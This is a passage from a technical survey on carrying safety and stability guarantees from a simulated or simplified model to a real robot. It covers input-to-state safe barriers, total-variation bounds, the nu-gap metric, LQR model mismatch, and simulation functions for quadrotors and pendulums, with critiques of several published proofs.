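Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, noticed that designers usually picked $\varepsilon$ by trial and error, without checking that the actuators could deliver the required input. In one of their examples, the input is limited to 15, but some choices of $\varepsilon$ required more than that to keep the state in the enlarged set. They derived the smallest $\varepsilon$ that the actuators can support at each state, and chose the parameters of $\varepsilon$ offline by solving a linear program over sample points that cover the safe set. For example, a robot that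 can reverse at no more than $u_{\max}$ needs $\varepsilon\ge1/(2h+u_{\max})$.

Their check covers the original safe set, but a disturbance can carry the state outside it. Suppose the robot can reverse at only 0.05 m/s. With $\varepsilon=20$, it can satisfy the condition everywhere on the safe side of the line, but a steady push of 0.1 m/s still carries it over the line at 0.05 m/s, and it keeps going. The designer should therefore check the whole enlarged set. For this robot, that check succeeds only if the robot can reverse at least as fast as the disturbance pushes it.

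Some disturbances also act where the input can't cancel them directly. Wind that carries a drone sideways changes its position, but the motors can change only its acceleration, so they correct the drift later. A heavier battery, by contrast, changes the robot's acceleration, which its brakes can also change. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the enlarged-set guarantee to walking robots, but like Kolathaya and Ames it assumes that the disturbance adds to the input.

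Ur Rehman, Labbadi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control of Integrator Chains with Mismatched Perturbations*, drop that assumption for systems in which the input drives one variable, which drives the next, as acceleration drives speed and speed drives position. Let $p$ be the distance from an obstacle, $v$ the speed away from it, and $\theta$ a bound on the whole disturbance. The barrier $h_1=p$ can't constrain the acceleration directly, because acceleration doesn't appear in $\dot h_1$. So they build a second barrier, which in its simplest form is

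$$h_2=\varrho\,h_1+v-\theta$$

for some positive gain $\varrho$. As long as $h_2\ge0$, the worst disturbance still leaves $\dot h_1\ge v-\theta\ge-\varrho h_1$, and the distance stays positive. The acceleration does appear in $\dot h_2$, so the controller can keep $h_2$ non-negative, with a further margin for the disturbance's effect on $h_2$ itself.

This preserves the original safe set, but the margins grow along the chain. With $\varrho=2$ and $\theta=0.1$, the margin grows from 0.1 in the first step to 0.22 in the second because $h_2$ is steeper than $h_1$. The construction also requires differentiating each margin, so Ur Rehman and colleagues replace the exact margin $\|\nabla h\|\theta$ with the smooth upper bound $\|\nabla h\|^2/(4\mu)+\mu\theta^2$. In the first step of the example, this bound equals the exact margin at $\mu=5$, but at $\mu=1$ it raises the margin from 0.1 to 0.26.

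Their gains grow without bound over time, and the proofs don't bound the input. Li and colleagues keep the input within the motor's limits but require the disturbance to act through the motor. Neither result covers a weak motor in a crosswind. All these arguments also assume that the source and target systems have the same state. Transferring a barrier between systems with different states requires additional methods.

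### How much the probability of a violation can rise

If large errors are possible but rare, no useful tube exists, and the designer has to accept a small probability of failure. Let $\delta$ now be the largest total variation distance between the source and target kernels at any state and action. We compare the two systems by running them side by side under the same policy, with their random outcomes chosen jointly, which is called a coupling.

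Whenever both runs are in the same state, they take the same action, and their next states can be chosen to coincide with probability at least $1-\delta$. As in Lobel and Parr's overlap argument, these factors multiply, so the two runs agree for all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^T$. If the target run contains a violation, then either the source run contains the same one or the runs have separated, so

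$$\mathbb P_{p^\star}(\text{violation within }T\text{ steps})\;\le\;\mathbb P_{\hat p}(\text{violation within }T\text{ steps})+1-(1-\delta)^T.$$

The added term is never more than $T\delta$, the simpler bound that follows from the simulation lemma. The table compares them for $\delta=0.001$.

| Steps | $T\delta$ | $1-(1-\delta)^T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 50% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
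| 5,000 | 500% | 99.3% |

As with Lobel and Parr's bound on cost, the sharper formula helps only where the risk is already too large. No better formula exists for the same information. Suppose, for example, that the source robot never skids and every skid on the target counts as a violation. If the target robot skids once in a thousand steps, its probabilities of violation are exactly those in the last column.

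Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for systems whose states carry labels such as "safe" or "in contact", and show that it is tight. It covers any property that depends only on the labels over a fixed number of steps, such as reaching a charger before touching a wall. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) uses their result to compare the chances that related states satisfy a finite-horizon requirement. The bound also limits how well anyone can tell the two systems apart. With $\delta=0.001$, an ideal observer who watches one run from a system picked by a coin toss can identify the system at most 52% of the time after 50 steps, and at most 82% after 1,000.

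Like every bound based on total variation, this one works badly for small steady errors. Even with 5 mm of positional noise in both systems, a steady 1 mm error brings the bound to 98% after 50 steps.

A real robot usually has both kinds of error, and the two arguments can be combined. Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened before, the lane robot's drift has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding 10 mm. Then all 50 drifts in a run are within 10 mm with probability at least 95%, and the robot stays in its tube whenever they are. A plan that stays at least 0.1 m from the edge of the lane therefore keeps the real robot in the lane for 50 steps with probability at least 95%, however large the rare skids are. Establishing the 10 mm and 0.1% bounds is a separate problem.

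## How different can two linear systems be and still share a controller?

Control theorists answered this question precisely between 1980 and the early 1990s. Their theorem concerns stability, meaning that disturbances die out in the closed loop. To apply it, the designer needs one number for the distance between the two systems and one for how robustly the controller stabilises the source system.

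### Why comparing systems without feedback misleads

Take a decaying system and a growing one, each with input $u$ and output $y$:

$$\dot y=-y+1000u\qquad\text{and}\qquad\dot y=y+1000u.$$

Under a constant input of 1, the decaying system levels off at 1,000 while the growing one increases exponentially. With the same controller, $u=r-y$, where $r$ is the desired output (called unit feedback), the equations become $\dot y=-1001y+1000r$ and $\dot y=-999y+1000r$. Both outputs settle within about 5 milliseconds, at values 0.2% apart, because the controller adds a $-1000y$ term that far outweighs the $+y$ term that made one system unstable.

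Conversely, two systems that respond almost identically without feedback may not be able to share a controller. *Robust Performance*, a chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, compares $\dot y=-y+100u$ with the same system after two lags of 25 milliseconds each are added at its input. After a unit step in the input, both outputs rise to 100 over several seconds along almost indistinguishable curves. With unit feedback, the system without lags settles in a few hundredths of a second. The lags are long on that timescale, so corrections in the lagged system arrive too late and the oscillations grow. Unit feedback would stabilise the lagged system only if the system's gain were below about 84 instead of 100.

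### The gap and the ν-gap

Engineers describe a linear system by its transfer function $P(s)$. At $s=i\omega$ this is a complex number whose magnitude is the factor by which the system amplifies a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, and whose angle is the phase shift of the wave. The decaying and growing systems have transfer functions $k/(s+1)$ and $k/(s-1)$, with $k=1000$.

Young (1998), in *Some Function-Theoretic Issues in Feedback Stabilisation*, credits Zames and El-Sakkary with bringing the gap metric into control theory in 1980. They compared two systems through their graphs. A system's graph is the set of all its input-output pairs with finite energy. The gap is the largest distance from a unit-energy pair in either graph to the nearest pair in the other, and it lies between 0 and 1.

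The gap stays meaningful even when two systems' outputs drift apart without limit, unlike a direct comparison of the outputs. *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, by Bernharsson and Åström, gives the example of $1/s$ and $1/(s+0.1)$. Under a constant input of 1, the output of $1/s$ grows forever, while the output of $1/(s+0.1)$ levels off at 10. The largest difference between their frequency responses is infinite, but their gap is only about 0.1.

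Vinnicombe's ν-gap, from the early 1990s, is easier to compute and never larger than the gap. For systems with one input and one output,

$$\delta_\nu(P_1,P_2)=\sup_\omega\frac{|P_1(i\omega)-P_2(i\omega)|}{\sqrt{\big(1+|P_1(i\omega)|^2\big)\big(1+|P_2(i\omega)|^2\big)}},$$

provided that the systems pass a test described below. If they fail it, the ν-gap is 1.

If the plane of complex numbers is wrapped around a sphere, with 0 at the south pole, infinity at the north pole and numbers of size 1 on the equator, the fraction is the straight-line distance between the two responses, scaled so that opposite points are 1 apart. Differences count most where the gain is near 1. At zero frequency the decaying system has response 1,000 and the growing one $-1{,}000$. Both points are very close to the north pole, so they are close together despite their opposite signs. For these two systems the fraction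 equals $2k/(1+k^2+\omega^2)$. It is largest at zero frequency, so the ν-gap is $2k/(1+k^2)$, or about 0.002. The lagged pair has a ν-gap of 0.98, although its curves without feedback looked the same. According to *Robust Performance*, Vinnicombe recommended values below one third for reasonable robustness.

The extra test is necessary because the sphere distance can be small even when feedback that stabilizes one system leaves the other unstable. If $k$ is 0.001 instead of 1,000, both responses lie near the south pole and the fraction again peaks at about 0.002. But unit feedback is too weak to stabilize the growing system, which becomes $\dot y=0.999y+0.001r$. The test requires $1+P_1(s)P_1(-s)$ and $1+P_2(s)P_1(-s)$ to have the same number of zeros in the right half of the complex plane. If they don't, any continuous path from $P_1$ to $P_2$ passes through a system at distance 1 from $P_1$.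 The pair passes for $k>1$ and fails for $k<1$, so the ν-gap is 1 at $k=0.001$.

### The stability margin and the theorem

Let the controller have transfer function $C$, so that unit feedback is $C=1$. If it stabilises $P$, its stability margin is

$$b_{P,C}=\inf_\omega\frac{|1+P(i\omega)C(i\omega)|}{\sqrt{\big(1+|P(i\omega)|^2\big)\big(1+|C(i\omega)|^2\big)}},$$

and otherwise the margin is 0. The fraction is the sphere distance between $P$ and $-1/C$. A system whose response equals $-1/C$ at some frequency makes $1+PC$ zero there, which puts the closed loop on the verge of sustained oscillation. The margin therefore measures how far the system stays from the response at which feedback fails.

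The theorem says that a controller that stabilises the source $P_0$ also stabilises the target $P$ if

$$b_{P_0,C}>\delta_\nu(P_0,P).$$

Georgiou and Smith proved the corresponding theorem for the gap in 1990, and Vinnicombe proved it for the ν-gap. The theorem holds because if the source is farther from $-1/C$ than from the target on the sphere, the target can't be at $-1/C$. The zero-counting test ensures that the closed loop hasn't become unstable on the way from one system to the other.

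The same picture gives the margin that remains on the target. Distances along the surface of a sphere obey the triangle inequality, and taking the arcsine converts straight-line distances into these. Hence

$$\arcsin b_{P,C}\;\ge\;\arcsin b_{P_0,C}-\arcsin\delta_\nu(P_0,P).$$

For the decaying system under unit feedback, the margin is $1/\sqrt2$, or roughly 0.71. This is about 350 times the ν-gap to the growing system, so the controller stabilises both. The formula guarantees a margin of at least 0.7057 on the growing system, and a direct calculation gives 0.7064. Bernharsson and Åström translate margins into older measures of robustness. For example, a margin of 0.71 means that the system's gain could rise by a factor of at least 5.8 before the loop became unstable.

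If the controller changes too, for instance because its hardware version differs slightly from the design, the arcsine of the ν-gap between the two controllers must also be subtracted. *Stabilization of Cascaded Two-Port Networked Systems with Simultaneous Nonlinear Uncertainties* (2020) credits Qiu and Davison with the corresponding condition for the gap. *Distance measures, RS conditions and RP guarantees* (Papageorgiou and Lanzon, 2006) extends the approach to other descriptions of model error and bounds how much the closed loop's performance changes.

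### In what sense the condition is the best possible

Suppose the designer knows only that a controller's margin on the source exceeds $\beta$, where $\beta$ is below the largest margin any controller achieves there. The controller is guaranteed to stabilise the target if the ν-gap between the two systems is at most $\beta$. If the ν-gap is larger, some controller with a margin above $\beta$ on the source fails to stabilise the target. Young concludes that no smaller distance could replace the ν-gap in the theorem.

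A particular controller may still stabilise both systems when the condition fails. For the lagged pair, the weaker controller $C=0.1$ does so because it lowers the loop gain from 100 to 10, although its margin on the source is 0.11, far below the ν-gap of 0.98.

The choice of units causes the problem here. If we measure the input in units a tenth of the size, the same physical controller has $C=1$ and the system's gain becomes 10. We then calculate a ν-gap of 0.34 and a margin of 0.71, so by the theorem the controller stabilises the lagged system with a margin of at least 0.42. Bernharsson and Åström mention that the margin depends on the scaling of inputs and outputs, so a designer should try several scalings before concluding that a controller won't transfer.

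One controller can also serve a collection of systems. *Prototypical Description and Controller Design for a Set of Systems* (2020) groups systems by their ν-gaps so that each group can share a controller.

### Estimating the distance from data

The formula for the ν-gap requires the target's transfer function, which the designer usually doesn't have. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas, 2026) estimates the ν-gap from experiments instead. The method applies the same random input to both systems and computes from the recorded outputs how much each frequency contributes to the distance. The next input puts more energy into the frequencies that contributed most. After enough rounds, nearly all the energy is at the worst frequency and the size of the computed signal approaches the ν-gap. The method also uses data from the first ten rounds to check the zero-counting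 condition.

Guerrero and colleagues tested the method on simulated gas turbines. They first estimated the ν-gap between a turbine model and a second set of parameters standing in for the real plant. The average estimate over 100 noisy runs approached the true value of 0.2172 after about 60 rounds. A controller whose margin on the model exceeds 0.2172 therefore stabilises the plant. For two General Electric turbines of different sizes, the ν-gap was 0.3323. The researchers suggest that a controller tuned on one may suit the other, but note that a guarantee would also require estimating the controller's margin.

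The method covers only systems with one input and one output, and its analysis assumes noise-free measurements. At the settings used, each round records 450 seconds of data, so 60 rounds on a real turbine would take seven and a half hours.

A designer may also know only a range of systems that the target could be. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) treats the systems as random quantities. It repeats an earlier warning that the gap can be a poor guide when a system has uncertain poles or zeros near the imaginary axis, where lightly damped vibrations have their poles.

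These results don't directly cover a neural-network policy, which is usually nonlinear and so has no transfer function. An engineer can linearise the policy and the robot around an operating point, but the theorem then guarantees stability only near that point.

### The cost of optimising for the wrong model

A controller that stabilises a system can still perform poorly. The linear-quadratic regulator is the standard problem for studying performance. The state follows $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, with random noise $w_t$, and the controller minimises the long-run average of $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$. The best controller has the form $u_t=K_\star x_t$. Solving the Riccati equation gives a matrix $P$ that describes how much each starting state adds to the sum of $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$ over time, and $K_\star$ is computed from $P$.

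Suppose the designer computes the best gain $\hat K$ for a source whose matrices differ from the target's by at most $\varepsilon$. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that for small enough $\varepsilon$, the target cost of $\hat K$ exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. The proof uses an exact formula for the cost $J(K)$ of any stabilising gain $K$ on the target:

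$$J(K)-J(K_\star)=\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma(K)\,(K-K_\star)^\top(R+B^\top PB)(K-K_\star)\Big),$$

where $\Sigma(K)$ is the long-run covariance of the state. The error in the gain appears twice, because $K_\star$ is at the bottom of a bowl and a small step away from the bottom barely raises the cost. The error in the gain is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the excess cost is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

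Suppose the target is $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$, with unit-variance noise and $Q=R=1$. Its lowest possible cost is 1.618. The source has a different coefficient on $x_t$ from the target.

| Source coefficient | Cost predicted by the source | Cost on the target | Excess over the best controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.604 | 1.618 | 0.0002 |
| 0.95 | 1.548 | 1.623 | 0.0053 |
| 0.90 | 1.484 | 1.640 | 0.0215 |

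Doubling the mismatch from 5% to 10% quadruples the excess cost but only roughly doubles the error in the source's prediction, from 0.075 to 0.156. Like the general cost bound, the prediction error grows roughly in proportion to the mismatch. It matters more than the excess to a designer who must keep the cost under a limit. With a limit of 1.5, the controller designed at 0.90 passes in simulation but fails on the target, where no controller could meet the limit.

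### How small must the error be?

No single limit on $\varepsilon$ works for every system. Mania and colleagues give the example of a target $x_{t+1}=x_t+\varepsilon u_t$ and a source $x_{t+1}=x_t$. The source's input has no effect, so no controller stabilises it, and there is no stabilising controller to transfer however small $\varepsilon$ is.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, express both the limit and the constant through the norm of $P$ on the target. After rescaling so that $R$ is the identity, $Q$ is at least the identity and the noise has unit covariance,

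$$J(\hat K)-J(K_\star)\le142\,\|P\|^8\varepsilon^2\qquad\text{for}\qquad\varepsilon\le\frac{1}{54\,\|P\|^5}.$$

With several state variables, the two inequalities measure $\varepsilon$ in different matrix norms. In the example $P=1.618$, so the bound is about $6{,}700\,\varepsilon^2$ and holds for errors up to 0.0017. The true excess is about $2.1\,\varepsilon^2$, roughly three thousand times smaller. If only the coefficient on $x_t$ is wrong, $\hat K$ stabilises the target for any source coefficient between 0 and about 2.35. The theorem shows how the excess scales, but it is too conservative to use as a numerical certificate here. Simchowitz and Foster also give a version of the limit that a designer can check from the source alone.

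For larger errors, a controller designed to be robust may be the better choice. Mania and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Dean and colleagues, whose robust controller tolerates larger errors but has an excess cost proportional to $\varepsilon$. The controller that ignores model error performs better only when the model is accurate.

Mania and colleagues extend the quadratic rate to controllers that receive only noisy measurements of part of the state. The tolerated error again depends on the system. They cite Doyle's classic result that optimal controllers of this kind have no guaranteed gain margin.

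### Stable systems can still cross limits

A stable system with a low average cost can still exceed its state limits. Under the best controller, the example target follows $x_{t+1}=0.382x_t+w_t$. If the noise is Gaussian, the state has a standard deviation of 1.08 and lies outside $\pm4$ about once in 4,600 steps.

Even without noise, a stable system can move a long way before it settles. The coupled errors from the discussion of Lipschitz constants, $x'=0.9x+v$ and $v'=0.9v$, decay to zero, but starting from $x=0$ and $v=1$, $x$ first climbs to 3.9. A robot with a wall at 3 would hit it. Ruling out such a collision requires a bound on the whole trajectory, such as a tube.

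Input limits can also make systems that are almost identical in the ν-gap behave very differently. Suppose the actuator in the decaying and growing systems can deliver at most 0.01. The input then contributes at most 10 to $\dot y$, so once the growing system's output exceeds 10, it keeps rising whatever the controller does. The decaying system recovers from any starting point. Their ν-gap is still 0.002, because the linear theory assumes the actuator can always deliver the input the controller commands.

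## Can a certificate be carried to a system with different states?

Engineers often design a quadrotor's collision certificate on a point mass, because a point mass's state is only six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. A quadrotor's state has twelve, because it also includes orientation and rate of rotation. Model mismatch compares the next states of two systems that start from the same state, so it can't be computed for these two systems, which have no state in common.

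The extra state variables matter for safety. A point mass can accelerate in any direction immediately, but a quadrotor's rotors push only along its own vertical axis, so it has to tilt back before it can brake. If tilting takes a quarter of a second, a quadrotor flying at 1.5 m/s covers almost 0.4 m in that time, and a certificate for the point mass doesn't account for that distance.

### Simulation functions and interfaces

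A simulation function $S(x_1,x_2)\ge0$ measures the distance between a source state $x_1$ and a target state $x_2$, which may have different numbers of coordinates. It comes with an interface, a controller that translates actions from one system to the other and keeps $S$ bounded. The two systems need a common output, such as position. In the strict version of the definition, the outputs are at most $\omega(S)$ apart, and under the interface

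$$\dot S\le-\alpha(S),$$

where $\omega$ and $\alpha$ are functions that increase from zero. Outputs that start close together then stay close.

For example, let the source be a point on a track whose speed $v$ the controller sets directly, up to 0.5 m/s in either direction. The target is a cart whose motor sets its acceleration $u$. If the point is at $z$ and the cart is at $p$ with speed $q$, a suitable interface is

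$$u=-4(p-z)-4(q-v).$$

If both start at rest in the same place, the cart never gets more than 184 mm from the point, whatever speeds the source's controller commands. A proof that the point stays 184 mm short of a wall therefore also proves that the cart never hits the wall. The cart needs up to 4.1 m/s² of acceleration to keep up. Interface gains of 16 and 8 would halve the 184 mm bound but double the acceleration needed. Here $S$ can be a quadratic function of $p-z$ and $q-v$. This function shrinks while $v$ is constant but jumps when $v$ changes, so the cart needs a looser definition of $S$ that allows for the source's input.

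*Control refinement for DAE systems* (2017) describes the same idea with sets. An approximate simulation relation of precision $\varepsilon$ is a set of paired states whose outputs are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Whatever the source does next, the interface has a target action that leads to another pair in the set. Such relations can be chained, for instance from a point to a cart to a more detailed cart, and their precisions add. The interface usually needs only the source's action and the two current states, but *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) also allows interfaces with memory.

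### The transferred control barrier function

Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, use a simulation function to turn a source barrier into a target barrier. Let $b_1$ be the source barrier, so that $b_1\ge0$ on the safe set and at every state some source input achieves $\dot b_1\ge-c_b b_1$. (They allow general increasing functions where this account uses constant rates.)

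Every target state $x_2$ first gets a partner $\Pi(x_2)$, the source state at which $S$ is smallest. The transferred barrier is the source barrier at the partner state, minus a margin:

$$b_2(x_2)=b_1(\Pi(x_2))-\phi(S),$$

where $S$ is the distance between $x_2$ and its partner. The margin $\phi$ is zero when $S$ is zero and grows with it.

As the target moves, its partner moves too, though perhaps not exactly as the source dynamics would move it. Suppose this discrepancy lowers $b_1$ by at most $c_rS$ per unit of time, that $S$ shrinks at the rate $c_S$, and that the margin is $\phi(S)=cS$. Then

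$$\dot b_2\;\ge\;-c_b b_1-c_rS+c\,c_S\,S\;=\;-c_b b_2+\big[c\,(c_S-c_b)-c_r\big]S.$$

If the bracket isn't negative, $b_2$ satisfies an ordinary barrier condition and the target never leaves the set where $b_2\ge0$. With $c_b=2$, $c_S=4$ and $c_r=0.2$, a margin of $0.1S$ is enough. If $S$ shrinks no faster than the barrier is allowed to fall, no linear margin can compensate for a discrepancy. For general functions, Bousias and colleagues derive a differential equation whose solution is the smallest margin that works.

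The designer also has to check that the target's own output is safe wherever $b_2\ge0$, since only the partner's safety follows directly. If $S$ is quadratic, the outputs can differ by an amount proportional to $\sqrt S$, which is larger than any margin linear in $S$ when $S$ is near zero.

To enforce the condition, a filter takes the input $u_{\text{nom}}$ that the ordinary controller wants and replaces it with the nearest input that keeps $b_2$ from falling too fast:

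$$\min_{u_2}\ \|u_2-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot b_2(x_2,u_2)\ge-c_b b_2+c_rS.$$

For a target whose dynamics are linear in the input, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. If the ordinary input already satisfies the constraint, the filter does not change it.

The main theorem of Bousias and colleagues states that $b_2$ is a valid barrier for the target, but its proof has a gap. A barrier guarantees that *some* source input keeps $b_1$ from falling too fast, while the proof assumes that every input does, including the one the interface produces. The interface here translates the target's inputs into source inputs, so the source follows the target, and a point mass can follow a quadrotor into an obstacle. For the theorem to hold, the target must always have an input that the interface translates into a safe source input.

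### The quadrotor experiment

The quadrotor doesn't always have such an input. For a spherical obstacle with centre $o$ and radius $\rho$, Bousias and colleagues use $h=\|p-o\|^2-\rho^2$ and the barrier $b_1=\dot h+kh$, where $p$ is now the position in three dimensions. Suppose $k=2$ and a level quadrotor is 2 m from the centre of a sphere with a radius of 1 m, at the same height, flying towards it at 1.5 m/s. Then $h=3$, $\dot h=-6$ and $b_1=0$, so the quadrotor is on the boundary of the certified set. Without horizontal acceleration, $b_1$ falls at 7.5 per second. A point mass could keep $b_1$ from falling by accelerating away from the sphere at 1.9 m/s². The level quadrotor's thrust is vertical, so changing it doesn't affect $\dot b_1$, and the quadratic program has no solution.

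Tilting would help, but the torques that tilt the quadrotor don't appear in the constraint. The filter can change only the thrust and passes on the ordinary controller's torques unchanged.

The experiment didn't test the margin either. The partner of a quadrotor state is the point-mass state with the same position and velocity, so $S$ is always zero, and so is the margin. The transferred barrier is the point-mass barrier evaluated at the quadrotor's position and velocity.

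In simulation, a planner found a collision-free path between spherical obstacles, but smoothing the path produced a trajectory that cut through them. With the filter on, the quadrotor left this trajectory near the obstacles and avoided them all. The spare clearance must have come from the enlarged obstacle radii in the barrier, because the margin, which Bousias and colleagues credit, was zero. The flight shows that the filter can work when the ordinary controller happens to tilt the quadrotor in a useful direction, which is a weaker result than the theorem.

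### A learned policy above a tracking loop

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) directly addresses the delay in tilting. It splits the state into an outer part (the quadrotor's position and velocity) and an inner part (its attitude and rate of rotation). In the reduced model used for training, the policy chooses the thrust and attitude, and the quadrotor takes up that attitude instantly. On the full system, a separate low-level controller steers the real attitude towards the chosen one.

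Let $X_t$ be the real inner state, $X_t^\star$ its reference and $e_t$ the expected distance between them. The theorem rests on six assumptions:

- The outer state doesn't affect how the inner state evolves.
- Given the same inner state and thrust, the reduced and full systems move the outer state identically.
- The low-level controller reduces old errors, so that $e_t\le\alpha e_{t-1}+\beta\,\mathbb E\|X_t^\star-X_{t-1}^\star\|$ with $\alpha<1$.
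- The expected changes in the reference add up to at most $D$ over the run.
- Both systems start with the same distribution of outer states.
- Changing the inner state by one unit changes the distribution of the next outer state by at most $L$ in total variation.

The last assumption turns tracking error into total variation mismatch. If the real attitude is $\|X_t-X_t^\star\|$ away from its reference, the next outer states of the two systems can be made to coincide except with probability $L\|X_t-X_t^\star\|$. On average, the two runs therefore separate at step $t$ with probability at most $Le_t$. Adding this up as in the general finite-horizon bound, and summing the geometric series for $e_t$, gives

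$$\mathbb P(\text{safe for }T\text{ steps})\;\ge\;1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D),$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of a violation on the reduced model. The published proof goes through the largest mismatch over all possible references, which the average tracking error can't bound. Averaging along the actual runs, as here, avoids this problem and leads to the same theorem.

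The horizon $T$ doesn't appear in the bound, but $D$ grows with every correction the policy makes, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a quadrotor that manoeuvres at all. Suppose gusts add random noise with a standard deviation of 50 mm/s to the velocity at each 0.05-second step. At hovering thrust, a pitch error of 0.01 radians changes the next velocity by 4.9 mm/s, which gives a total variation distance of about 0.039, so $L$ is 3.9 per radian. With a very fast low-level controller that removes 80% of the error at each step, $\alpha=\beta=0.2$ and the added risk is about $0.98D$. Tilting by 10 degrees to brake and then levelling out gives $D=0.35$ radians, which adds 34 percentage points to the bound. With a controller that removes only 20% of the error per step, a total change of 0.2 degrees would add 5 percentage points.

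Rabiei and colleagues simulated a 1 kg quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. It had to reach the point (9, 9) without its horizontal position ever exceeding 9, so the goal was on the edge of the safe set. They trained one policy on the reduced model and ran it on the full model with low-level controllers of different speed and damping, using 100 random starts for each setting. Violations occurred only when the controller's natural frequency was at most 5 rad/s and its damping ratio at most 0.6, where tracking errors were also large. The other settings had no violations, but zero in 100 starts is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%.

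These results support the qualitative claim that better tracking preserves safety, but they don't test the bound. The simulation has no noise in its equations, so any attitude error gives a total variation distance of 1 and no finite $L$ exists. The training constraint also differs from the theorem's, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps in a run to $\delta=0.025$. The training code divides the discounted count by the length of the run before comparing it with 0.025, which would allow at least five unsafe steps in a run of 200.

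### Learning the relation, the controller or the barrier

Finding a simulation function by hand is difficult for most systems, and Bousias and colleagues name learning one from data as the next step. Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, had already proposed a way to do it. They train two neural networks using simulators of both systems. One gives each pair of states a score between 0 and 1, and pairs that score at least 0.5 and have outputs within $\varepsilon$ count as related. The other network is the interface. (They chose a score because the classical kind of simulation function made training numerically unstable.)

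The networks are checked on a grid of state pairs and source inputs. Every starting state of the source must have a related starting state on the target, and every related pair must lead to a pair with a higher score. These conditions include safety margins, which must cover any change in the networks and the dynamics between grid points. Lipschitz constants limit how large that change can be. If the check succeeds, the interface can transfer any source controller to the target, whatever its task. The case studies were a vehicle and a double inverted pendulum.

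The method is limited to small systems because its grid has to cover the states of both systems together. A point mass has six state coordinates and a quadrotor has twelve, so a grid with 20 values per coordinate would contain about $3\times10^{23}$ pairs of states. Considering only pairs whose positions are close would still leave far too many.

Two related methods avoid pairs by requiring the source and target to have the same states, so they can't transfer a certificate from a point mass to a quadrotor. *Transfer of Safety Controllers Through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model* (Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2024) keeps the same barrier and uses a network to learn a new controller. The network is an inverse-dynamics model that finds the input that takes the target to the next state the source would have reached.

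An inverted pendulum shows what the network has to learn. With mass $m$, length $l$, angle $\theta$ and torque $u$, its angular acceleration is $(9.8/l)\sin\theta+u/(ml^2)$. If the source has $m=l=1$ and the target has $m=1.2$ and $l=1.1$, the target moves exactly like the source under torque $u$ when the target's own torque is $1.45u+1.29\sin\theta$. This example doesn't need a network, but the method also works when the designer has simulators but no equations.

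Let $\mathcal E$ be the largest distance between the two next states at any grid point, and let every state be within $r$ of a grid point. This method uses a barrier $B$ that is negative at the start and positive on the unsafe set, and requires $B$ to fall by at least $\eta$ at every step on the source. The validity condition is

$$L_B\,(L_\dagger\,r+\mathcal E)\le\eta,$$

where $L_B$ is the barrier's Lipschitz constant and $L_\dagger$ is the sum of the two closed loops' constants. The largest possible rise in $B$ due to imperfect imitation is then no more than the drop the source guarantees. During training, the barrier conditions also steer the network, so it learns which imitation errors matter for safety. Nadali and colleagues ran three case studies, including one with pendulums of different masses and lengths.

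An earlier paper, Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), *Transfer Learning for Barrier Certificates*, keeps the controller and learns a new barrier. One network proposes barrier values for the target, while a second tries to distinguish them from the source barrier's values. Training continues until the proposed barrier meets its conditions at every grid point with a margin $\eta$, and $Lr\le\eta$, where $L$ is the new barrier's Lipschitz constant. For a pendulum with $m=l=1$ as the source, the training times were:

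| Target mass | Target length | Minutes to converge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 7 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 19 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | did not converge |

Training a barrier from scratch took about 50 minutes. In a second case study, an electric motor's resistance rose by half and its other parameters by about 10%, and the transfer took 5 minutes instead of 35. Nadali and colleagues conclude from the last row that the old controller can't be used on such a different pendulum. But training can fail even when a valid barrier exists, so the result in that row doesn't prove that the controller can't be used.

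The published validity condition for the new barrier, $Lr\le\eta$, leaves out a term. Between grid points, both $B(x)$ and its value at the next state can change, so the left-hand side should be $L(1+L_f)r$, where $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop. For the pendulum with mass 1.2 and length 1.1, the reported values are $L=1.9$, $r=0.001$ and $\eta=0.002$. The published condition holds, since $0.0019\le0.002$. But with $L_f$ at least 1.01, the corrected left-hand side is at least 0.0038, and the condition fails. $L$ is also estimated from sampled slopes, so it may be too low.

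Both barrier methods require $B$ to fall by a fixed amount at every step, which is impossible however fine the grid is. $B$ would eventually drop below any limit, but a Lipschitz function on a bounded set of states is bounded below. For example, $B$ can't fall at all while the pendulum is at rest. The designer should instead require the next value of $B$ to be at most $-\eta$ wherever $B\le0$. This is achievable, and the inverse-dynamics condition then guarantees that the target stays where $B\le0$. For the retrained barrier, it is enough that $B(f(x_i))\le-L L_f r$ at every grid point $x_i$ with $B(x_i)\le Lr$, where $f$ is the target's closed loop.

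### The relation has to hold on the real target

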